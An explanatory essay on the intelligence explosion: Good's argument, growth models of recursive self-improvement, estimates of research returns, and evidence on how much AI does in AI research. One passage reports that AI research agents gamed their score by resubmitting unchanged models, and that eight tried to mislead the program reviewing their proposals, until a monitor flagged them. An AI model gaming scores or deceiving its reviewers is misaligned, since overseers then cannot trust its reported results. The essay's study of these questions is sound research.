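# The Intelligence Explosion, with Babel and Pentecost as Pictures of Its Social Outcome

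## What is an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) contributes so much to AI research that AI progress becomes much faster. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which researchers use an AI system to build a better one sooner than they otherwise would have, and the better system then helps them more. If each round brings enough improvement and happens quickly enough, abilities that might have taken decades to develop could arrive within years or months. Nobody knows whether the loop would behave this way over many rounds, and the people who study it disagree sharply.

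### Good's argument

The term comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations of the passage sometimes leave out this condition.

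The premises support one round of improvement. People built the ultraintelligent machine, and the machine designs better than people do, so it should be able to design a machine better than itself. Even this assumes that "better at design" means producing better designs, when it might only mean reaching the same result faster and more cheaply. But an explosion needs many rounds. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that Good left implicit the step in which the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on.

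The argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that the gains keep coming. The philosopher David Chalmers called this assumption the "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Suppose the thesis is false, and the first round of improvement adds ten points on some scale of ability, while each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain would never exceed twenty points, even if the rounds went on forever. Hall (2007) made a related objection in *Self-Improving AI*. Even if humans can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine can build another of the same level, it does not follow that either the humans or the machine could improve themselves without limit.

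Eliezer Yudkowsky is among the best-known defenders of Good's thesis, but his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats Good's "unquestionably" as an open problem. The paper uses the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, as an illustration. Splitting uranium atoms released neutrons, which could split further atoms, and the outcome depended on how many new neutrons each neutron led to on average. Below one, the reaction dies away; slightly above one, it grows steadily; far above one, it is a bomb. Yudkowsky calls the corresponding possibilities for AI "fizzle", "combustion" (AI gradually speeds up growth across the whole economy) and "explosion". Enrico Fermi, who ran the experiment, could calculate beforehand roughly when the reaction would start to sustain itself, but AI research has no comparably precise theory.

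### From one program to a research company

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea back before Good, to lectures about machines that build other machines, which the mathematician John von Neumann gave at the University of Illinois in 1949. Von Neumann said that a machine below a critical size could only produce something simpler than itself, while one above that size could produce something more complex, and the process could become "explosive". Good had already published a first version of his argument in 1959, in which the outcome could be either utopia or the extermination of the human race.

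In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, and changes to human biology. He argued that smarter minds, however they arose, would speed up progress, including the creation of still smarter minds on a still shorter timescale. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

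In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky narrowed the idea to a single program, which he called a "seed AI". The entry *Seed AI* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, describes a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help, starting from minimal ability and ending at or above the human level. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave this idea its strictest mathematical form in the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that can change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial.

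Yampolskiy (2015) distinguished three levels of self-modifying software in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Some programs, such as certain computer viruses, alter their own code without getting better at anything. Others search for improvements by a fixed method, and the returns diminish. Only software that improves its own method of improvement has a chance of open-ended growth.

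The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a large audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It describes the speed of improvement more generally, as the effort going into it divided by the difficulty of making further gains. Humans can supply nearly all of that effort at the start. Bostrom calls the point after which most of it comes from the AI the "crossover". On his account, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence might take anything from minutes to centuries.

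That was a step towards the present meaning, which has shifted further as the technology has changed. A modern AI model's abilities are stored in billions of numbers set by a long and expensive training process, not in source code that a person or a machine could read and improve. Experimental systems do modify themselves, but Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that many of them change what surrounds the model: its instructions, its memory, its tools and the code that coordinates its work. To get a substantially better model, somebody usually has to devise and run a better training process. At a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, the research staff do this by proposing changes, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next.

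So the self-improving system is now the company's whole research operation, including its people, chips and current models, and the feedback grows stronger as AI takes over more of the staff's work. This change is gradual and began some time ago. In one of Ord's examples of AI helping AI research, an AI system in 2022 found a more efficient method for matrix multiplication, the basic arithmetic operation of neural networks.

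### Process, acceleration, level, singularity

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Ord uses the term even when humans do almost all of the work or the gains quickly fade.

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration that recursive self-improvement might cause. A company whose AI tools make its researchers ten per cent faster has some recursive self-improvement but no explosion. An explosion is also different from rapid economic growth. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled an economy that runs on software copies of human brains and doubles in size within months, although no mind in the model is smarter than a person.

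Superintelligence is a level of ability at which AI greatly exceeds the best humans, or large organisations of humans, in nearly all cognitive work. An explosion could reach it quickly, but decades of ordinary research might get there too, and an explosion might stall first. Vinge distinguished two ways of exceeding humans. A mind of human quality could run much faster than a brain, or a mind could be qualitatively better. He doubted that a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand subjective years, would arrive at any human insight.

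"Singularity" is used the most loosely of these words. In mathematics, some growth equations (the next section explains which) have a finite-time singularity, meaning that the modelled quantity goes to infinity at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real AI to do this; the infinity marks where the equation can no longer describe the world. Vinge used the word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, after which existing ways of predicting the future would fail. Many people now use it for the entire subject.

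In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky complained that discussions of "the singularity" mixed up three separate claims: that technological change accelerates along predictable curves, that nobody can foresee a world containing minds smarter than ours, and that intelligence that improves intelligence sets off a runaway feedback loop. In their strong forms, the claims conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that smarter-than-human AI will neither make the future unpredictable nor change the trend.

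### What goes into a better model

An AI model is, roughly, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a program repeatedly runs the model on enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Running the finished model to answer a question or do a task is called inference. Both training and inference take computing power, or "compute", which is the amount of arithmetic the available chips can perform. More chips, better chips and longer runs provide more compute.

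Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. If a new training method reaches last year's performance with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled, and the developer can either use less computing power or train a stronger model. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, and that algorithmic efficiency has grown about three times a year. "Effective" training compute, the product of the two, was therefore growing more than tenfold a year. It grew by a factor of between 100,000 and a million between GPT-2 and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models released about four years apart. GPT-2 wrote grammatical but mostly meaningless sentences, while GPT-4 could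 answer sophisticated questions about science and law.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps. It might write code, run it, read the error message, fix the fault and start the next experiment, with no person directing each step. Agents matter to the argument for an intelligence explosion because they can do research work instead of only answering researchers' questions, and a company can run many copies at once.

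MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated how fast such a workforce could grow. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for inference was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI workers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort worldwide grows by less than five per cent. The figures date from March 2025 and measure labour rather than discoveries. Twenty-five times as many researchers would not make 25 times as much progress if they duplicated one another's work or had to wait for the same chips.

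### Three feedback loops

AI can speed up its own development by three routes, and they differ mainly in how long a round takes.

In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, training methods and data, which produce a better model on the same chips. In the chip-design loop, AI systems help design faster or more economical chips, and future models train and run on those. Ord notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec modelled this loop decades ago. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots help build and operate more chip factories, along with the power stations and machinery they need. The additional chips run more AI workers, which can help build more factories.

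The software loop could run fastest because little of it involves making physical things. A developer can test a new training method on chips it already owns. A small experiment might take hours, and a full training run takes weeks or months. The developer can then quickly copy the new model onto every suitable chip in a data centre. By contrast, a new chip design takes months to manufacture, and the chips then have to be installed. A new factory takes years to build.

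Yudkowsky's nuclear example shows how much such delays can matter. The number of neutrons in the Chicago pile doubled every two minutes, and it grew that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. With the same multiplication factor and no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Ord calls the equivalent delay for AI the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the improved successor it helped to build.

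A software-only intelligence explosion would run on software improvements alone, while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed. Much of the recent debate concerns this case because it could arrive with the least warning. It is also the case most exposed to a shortage of computing power, because AI researchers need chips for their experiments and the software loop does not make any. The two hardware loops are slower, but they would relieve that shortage and could sustain growth after the easy software gains ran out.

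A fast software loop would run inside a company that already had the chips and the best models, and Ord expects it to widen the gap between a leader and a rival only a few months behind. How fast AI improves could therefore affect who holds the resulting capability, and religious and political writers have used two biblical stories to discuss this. In the story of Babel, a people with one language build a great tower and end up unable to understand one another. It stands for a future in which a few hold advanced AI and impose one direction on everyone. In the story of Pentecost, people from many nations hear one message, each in their own language. It stands for a future in which advanced AI reaches many groups, who keep their own languages and purposes and understand one another better.

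## When does self-improvement accelerate, and when does it fade?

A feedback loop does not always accelerate. Interest in a savings account earns further interest, but at a fixed rate the balance takes as long to double the tenth time as the first. AI improving AI is a similar feedback loop, and *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, examines when such loops accelerate. Mathematical work on the question usually starts from one short equation.

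### The growth equation

Let A stand for the capability of AI systems, on some scale where higher is better. The equation is:

dA/dt = kA^p

The term dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and p, the growth exponent, sets how strongly current capability drives further improvement. Doubling A doubles the speed if p is 1 and quadruples it if p is 2. If p is 0, the speed stays the same however capable the AI becomes, and A rises in a straight line.

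Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.7 a year. For p = 1 the solution is A = e^(0.7t), where t is the time in years. For any other p it is A = (1 + (1 − p) × 0.7t)^(1/(1 − p)). Three values of p give these results:

| Time | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 years | 5.8 | 8.2 | 15 |
| 5 years | 14 | 33 | 411 |
| 7 years | 30 | 134 | about 310 million |
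| 7.14 years | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The three cases have completely different outcomes after seven years, but after one year they are almost identical, and measures of AI capability are too rough to tell them apart.

The time A takes to double explains the difference. With p = 1, every doubling takes about a year, as in the savings account. With p = 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, so A never stops growing, but the growth fades. With p = 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time. The first takes 0.92 years, the second 0.80, the third 0.70, and so on. Infinitely many of these intervals add up to about 7.1 years, so A reaches infinity at that date, the finite-time singularity.

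### Jones's model, with AI as the workforce

The equation does not explain why p should have one value and not another. For that, researchers borrow a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In this model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating or hindering one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress; if λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. AI researchers, for example, have already learned to delete duplicated text from their training data, and nobody can make that discovery again. The larger β is, the more effort each further percentage increase in A requires.

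With a fixed number of researchers, only A^(1−β) changes on the right side of the equation. Its exponent is below 1 whenever β is above zero, so progress fades. Jones attributed the steady exponential progress of the past to exponential growth in the number of researchers.

AI could change this, because better software is also a bigger workforce. Suppose that AI systems already do research as well as people and do all of it. Let A now be the efficiency of those systems, meaning how much work of a given quality a developer gets from each unit of computing power, and let C be the total computing power that runs them. The amount of research labour is then L = CA, and substituting it into Jones's equation gives:

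dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and this is the original growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β. Ord uses this derivation to explain the approach in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), an economics paper that treats AI as one sector in a network of sectors that speed one another up.

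With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies useful research effort by 2^0.5, or 1.41. The next proportional gain also becomes harder by a factor of 2^0.4, or 1.32. Effort rises more than difficulty, so the growth rate goes up by about 7 per cent with every doubling. If ideas ran out modestly faster, with β at 0.6, difficulty would rise by a factor of 1.52 and the growth rate would instead fall by about 7 per cent with every doubling.

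Ord writes r for the exponent, which is p here, but many other papers write r for the ratio λ/β and call it the "returns to research". The two are easy to confuse because the threshold is 1 for both. The ratio determines whether growth accelerates, but calculating how sharply also requires λ or β. For example, a ratio of 1.2 corresponds to p = 1.17 if λ is 1, and to p = 1.05 if λ is 0.3. With the same k as before, A would reach infinity after about nine years in the first case and 29 in the second.

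### Estimates of the returns to research

The ratio λ/β is popular because it is easier to measure than λ or β separately. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δL^λ A^(−β), which stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. So in a field that has grown steadily, λ/β is the growth rate of output (A) divided by the growth rate of research effort (L). If the ratio is 1, each doubling of research input doubles efficiency once, which is just enough to double AI labour again.

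The method gives a low figure for the economy as a whole. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, report that US productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014 while research inputs grew by 5.15 per cent, a ratio of about 0.27. Software has done much better. They estimated the ratio for five kinds of program, where efficiency means reaching the same result with less computation (or, in reinforcement learning, with less experience):

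| Software | Period | Measure of research effort | Estimate of λ/β | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 2013–2024 | Tests of proposed changes per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Authors publishing in the field | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | Authors publishing in the field | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
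| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | Authors publishing in the field | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1998–2018 | Authors publishing in the field | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The chess estimate is the only one below 1, and it has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of the program's strength and a daily record of the testing that went into it. For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only the average speed of progress over a decade or so, which they combined with deliberately vague prior assumptions. They warn that they cannot tell from so little data whether Jones's model fits these fields at all.

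The chess result also depends heavily on the method. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55 per cent a year) by that of testing (23 per cent) gives a ratio of 2.4, well above the threshold, but fitting the full model to the same data gives 0.83, below it. For the US economy, where productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in parallel for decades, the data could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on progress.

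*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats these results as inconclusive evidence that returns to software research may be high enough for growth to accelerate. Later estimates have not settled the matter. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, divided growth rates across several fields and got a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, got 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1, but they consider the data weak, think the model probably has the wrong form, and argue that only targeted experiments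 will make much progress.

The newest estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which also collects the earlier figures, mainly uses the yearly fall in the computation that freely downloadable models need to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test. Pooled with three estimates from training, this implies that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Research staff at the leading developers grew about 2.4-fold a year, drawing on headcounts from Ho and Whitfill and from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

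All these numbers may be biased as well as imprecise. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that estimates for AI research have mostly used the efficiency of training, although the efficiency of running a finished model determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can run. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones, so some of what looks like pure software progress may have depended on more chips. Economists have also tested models like Jones's only on growth of a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

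Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, question a different step. In their version, the condition for an explosion is that the product of three factors exceeds 1: the return to research (λ/β in Jones's notation), how much a more efficient algorithm raises an AI's capabilities, and how much greater capabilities raise research output. Using L = CA assumes that the last two multiply to 1, so that doubling efficiency always doubles research labour. That may be reasonable once AI does all the research, but while research still depends heavily on people and experiments, doubling efficiency has a smaller effect.

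Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues found almost no evidence on how strongly research output responds to AI capabilities. They roughly estimate that, for self-improvement to accelerate, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks, would have to be worth about 15 per cent more research effort. Judging by the last two years of progress, they think the current effect is smaller than that. This result and a ratio above 1 could both be correct, since the loop might be too weak to explode now but become strong enough as AI takes over more of the work.

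### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

So far, growth faster than exponential has always meant growth that reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this is an accident of writing the equation with a power of A. More generally, the speed of improvement could be any function of present capability:

dA/dt = f(A)

To find out whether A ever becomes infinite, one adds up the time that each part of the climb takes. If A is rising at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The whole climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity therefore takes:

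t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite and f(A) stays positive as A grows, A reaches infinity at time t*. If the integral is infinite, A never reaches infinity in finite time. For f(A) = 0.7A^1.2, starting from A = 1, the integral equals 1/(0.7 × 0.2), or about 7.14 years, the date in the first table. For f(A) = 0.7A, the integral is infinite, which is why exponential growth has no singularity.

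Ord then considers dA/dt = A log A. The growth rate is log A, which rises with A, so growth eventually overtakes every exponential. But A stays finite at every date, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which increases very slowly but without limit. The exact solution is A = A₀^(e^t). Starting from 2, A is about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four.

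A natural assumption is that each AI researcher's output rises slightly with the size of the community, because researchers learn a little from one another. If there are A researchers and each one's output is proportional to log A, total output is proportional to A log A. Ord found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had already preferred this form to a power of A above 1, because Kurzweil could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

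On its own, this is a fairly small gap in the standard picture. Only a narrow range of functions, such as A log A, lies between exponential growth and growth to infinity in finite time, and Ord concedes that a little duplicated work could push a real process out of that range. The range becomes much wider once the model accounts for how long each round of improvement lasts.

### Generation time

A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain in capability immediately sped up the next. AI is actually developed in rounds, and a better model helps only once its training is finished. Ord therefore replaces the smooth curve with a staircase. Each round takes a certain amount of time, called the generation time, and adds f(A) to the current capability level A.

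Suppose that every round takes six months and adds f(A) = A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in two and a half years, which is far faster than exponential growth. The corresponding differential equation reaches infinity after six months, when stepwise growth has only brought A to 2. As long as the rounds do not get shorter, no choice of f(A) can make A infinite by any date, because only finitely many rounds fit before then and each adds a finite amount.

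Now suppose the rounds do get shorter, each half as long as the last. The first takes six months, the second three, and the third one and a half. Nine months have passed after two rounds, ten and a half after three, and eleven and a quarter after four. The total never passes twelve months, so infinitely many rounds fit within one year. If A gains even one point in each, it passes every finite level before the year is over.

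Ord states as a theorem that a singularity happens if and only if two conditions hold. First, the generation times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a finite journey into infinitely many steps. Second, A must grow without bound as the rounds continue. The earlier example of gains that halve with every round fails the second condition, however quickly the rounds pass.

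Rounds need not halve in length to meet the Zeno condition, but getting shorter is not enough. If the rounds took six months, three months, two months, one and a half months, and so on (six months divided by the number of the round), they would become arbitrarily short, yet their total length would grow without limit. About 12,000 rounds would fill five years, and later rounds would fill any longer period. Rounds of these lengths would not produce a singularity, even if each one improved A by an astronomical factor.

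The idea of shrinking rounds is much older than Ord's theorem. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, building on Solomonoff. Computing speeds had been doubling every two years. If AI systems running on those computers did the research, each doubling would still take two years of their working time, but this would shrink to one calendar year after the first doubling, six months after the second, and so on. The infinite series of doublings would be over within four years. In Ord's terms, the argument works only because it assumes that everything in the loop speeds up along with the computers.

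An observer therefore can't rely on falling doubling times as a warning sign, because they can fall towards zero while every round still takes six months, if each round brings a bigger gain. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and stay finite for ever, though readers of the economic models might conclude that it was heading for infinity. Measurements over a limited period can't settle whether growth is heading for infinity, because later changes can outweigh the current trend. An estimate of λ/β above 1 is some evidence for continued acceleration, but that conclusion assumes the same equation will still hold at levels of capability nobody has reached. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier developers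 to report their generation times.

### What stops the rounds from shrinking

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops that might contribute to self-improvement take seconds, such as changing a model's scaffold, the code that manages its instructions and tools. Others take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips.

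Slow loops of self-improvement still limit the fast ones. A model can rewrite its own scaffold thousands of times in a day, but if the model itself stays the same, the useful rewrites soon run out. Further progress then requires training a new model. Eth and Davidson considered a case in which AI systems keep making training faster, so each new generation arrives sooner. Even then, training time would presumably reach a minimum. Some experiments also need a certain amount of computation to produce results, and scarce computing power could make each round of improvement longer still.

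A floor on the length of each round rules out the singularity but still allows extremely fast progress. Suppose each round improves A by 10 per cent. With rounds of six months, A grows by 21 per cent a year. With monthly rounds it roughly triples each year, and with weekly rounds it grows about 140-fold. In practice, the minimum length of a round may matter more than whether the equation has a singularity.

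Ord combines these pieces into a likely sequence. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds become shorter and the growth rate rises, so for a while progress is faster than exponential. When the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, but much steeper. Finally, it levels off as A approaches some ceiling.

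Many things could set that ceiling. Training data might lack the information for certain skills, or neural networks might be far from the best possible use of the chips. Physics also imposes limits. Hutter expects them to prevent a singularity in the strict sense, but today's computers are so far from those limits that even if progress stopped there, the world would be vastly different from this one.

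Progress could become dangerously fast without an explosion. If AI made research ten times faster and the growth curve otherwise kept its shape, each year would bring a decade of progress, and a rival six months behind the leader would trail by what used to be five years of work.

### More efficient is not the same as more intelligent

The derivation from Jones's model leaves out gains in intelligence. A stands for efficiency, so when A doubles, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but none of them is any smarter. Ord says that such a model describes an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", and that actually modelling an intelligence explosion remains to be done. Hutter similarly distinguishes exploding speed from exploding intelligence, and asks whether the inhabitants of a simulated society would notice anything if everything in it sped up equally.

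Leaving intelligence out could bias the result in either direction. Ord regards the efficiency model as roughly a lower bound, since a developer can always use some of its AI labour to make the systems smarter, and presumably would if that worked better. Tadepalli worries that the model could instead overestimate progress. If only the total amount of labour counts, then enough first-year computer science students must be able to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since a very large number of mediocre AI researchers may be no substitute for a few excellent ones.

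Tadepalli's model separates efficiency from capability, defined as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough for self-improvement to accelerate. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks more and more efficiently, but the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

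Tadepalli estimated the growth of capability from the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures for each new model. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon of new models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people, assuming that the work is distributed across short and long tasks as it is in METR's test. After subtracting the progress that came from more computing power, the estimated returns for capability are 3.45, which is above the threshold of 1, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

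Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The simulations are mainly useful for showing which inputs the uncertainty comes from. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of it, more than knowing all the other inputs together. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. In it, AI never takes over every task, and AI with better research judgement than any human counts only as a cheaper way of doing a task that AI could already do.

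It is hard to let A stand for intelligence itself, because intelligence has no agreed scale. Ord shows why this matters with chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, the standard rating system. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and on the underlying scale, which tracks the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same programs have improved exponentially. In the growth equation, p would be 0 on the Elo scale and 1 on the underlying scale. The choice of scale can therefore determine whether growth counts as faster than exponential. It usually doesn't affect whether growth has a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm.

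Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI stopped making mistakes on a certain kind of task, its average time between failures would be infinite, but its accuracy would only have reached 100 per cent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. Unlimited efficiency might also not help much with work whose quality can't be scored automatically, which today's training methods handle less well.

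A real gain in general ability does not necessarily strengthen the loop. Yampolskiy distinguishes software that improves by a fixed method from software that improves the method itself. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that this distinction also applies to today's AI agents. If the method stays fixed and each round adds about as much as the last, p is close to zero and progress is linear, however good the agent becomes.

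## How much of AI research do AI systems now do?

AI systems now do a large share of the practical work in AI research. They write most of the code at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they can beat experienced researchers at raising a score that a person has chosen. Outside evaluators estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. An intelligence explosion depends on these gains compounding, with each generation of AI speeding up research more than the last, and nobody has yet shown that they do.

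How much AI speeds up a project depends on how long the tasks it takes over used to take, not on their number. If AI instantly did nine-tenths of the tasks, but the remaining tenth had always taken half of the time, the project would finish only twice as fast.

### Work with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents could do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. They chose ten common failures, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small, freely downloadable model.

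In each round, an agent read a shared survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the team's attempts. It proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve on all of them to score above zero. A separate program disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

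The agents made progress on all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The team's top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, and the highest of 150 noisy scores is partly due to luck. More surprisingly, when Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and 30 from whatever the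 agents chose themselves, the two groups did about equally well.

A monitoring system, also built on Claude, flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In most of these cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 methods was included in the reported results.

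In mathematics, checking can be far more reliable. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists results that AI produced in 2026, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones on problems without special structure. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A model can fail at such a proof thousands of times without anyone having to read the attempts, because the checker rejects each one.

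Automatic checking also helps in training. A developer can have a model attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that pass, which makes success more likely next time. There is no such test for choosing a research question. It may take years to find out whether a question was worth asking, and researchers may disagree even then. In this case, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed the question long before an AI answered it.

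The speed of a training program is easy to measure, and AI models have become much better at increasing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which each new model has to make the code that trains a small AI run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

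It is harder to know whether a result from a small experiment will hold for a full-sized model. In another Anthropic experiment, agents studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

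### Choosing what to try

Researchers often call the ability to pick good questions and promising methods "research taste". *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for human experts. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

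The test has only 92 pairs, so someone who flipped a coin for each one would score between 40 and 60 per cent about 19 times in 20. The original 60 per cent is therefore only weak evidence that the best model had any judgement, and the November scores do not show that newer models are worse. But they also give no sign that taste is improving as other abilities are.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a much larger test of proposals that models write themselves. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the research literature in four fields as it stood in 2025, and the paper compares them with work published in those fields in 2026. The models chose tasks and methods similar to those of human researchers, but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches.

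An AI proposal that matches no human paper might still contain a good idea that people overlooked, so the researchers asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which came from AI. The AI proposals were closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst.

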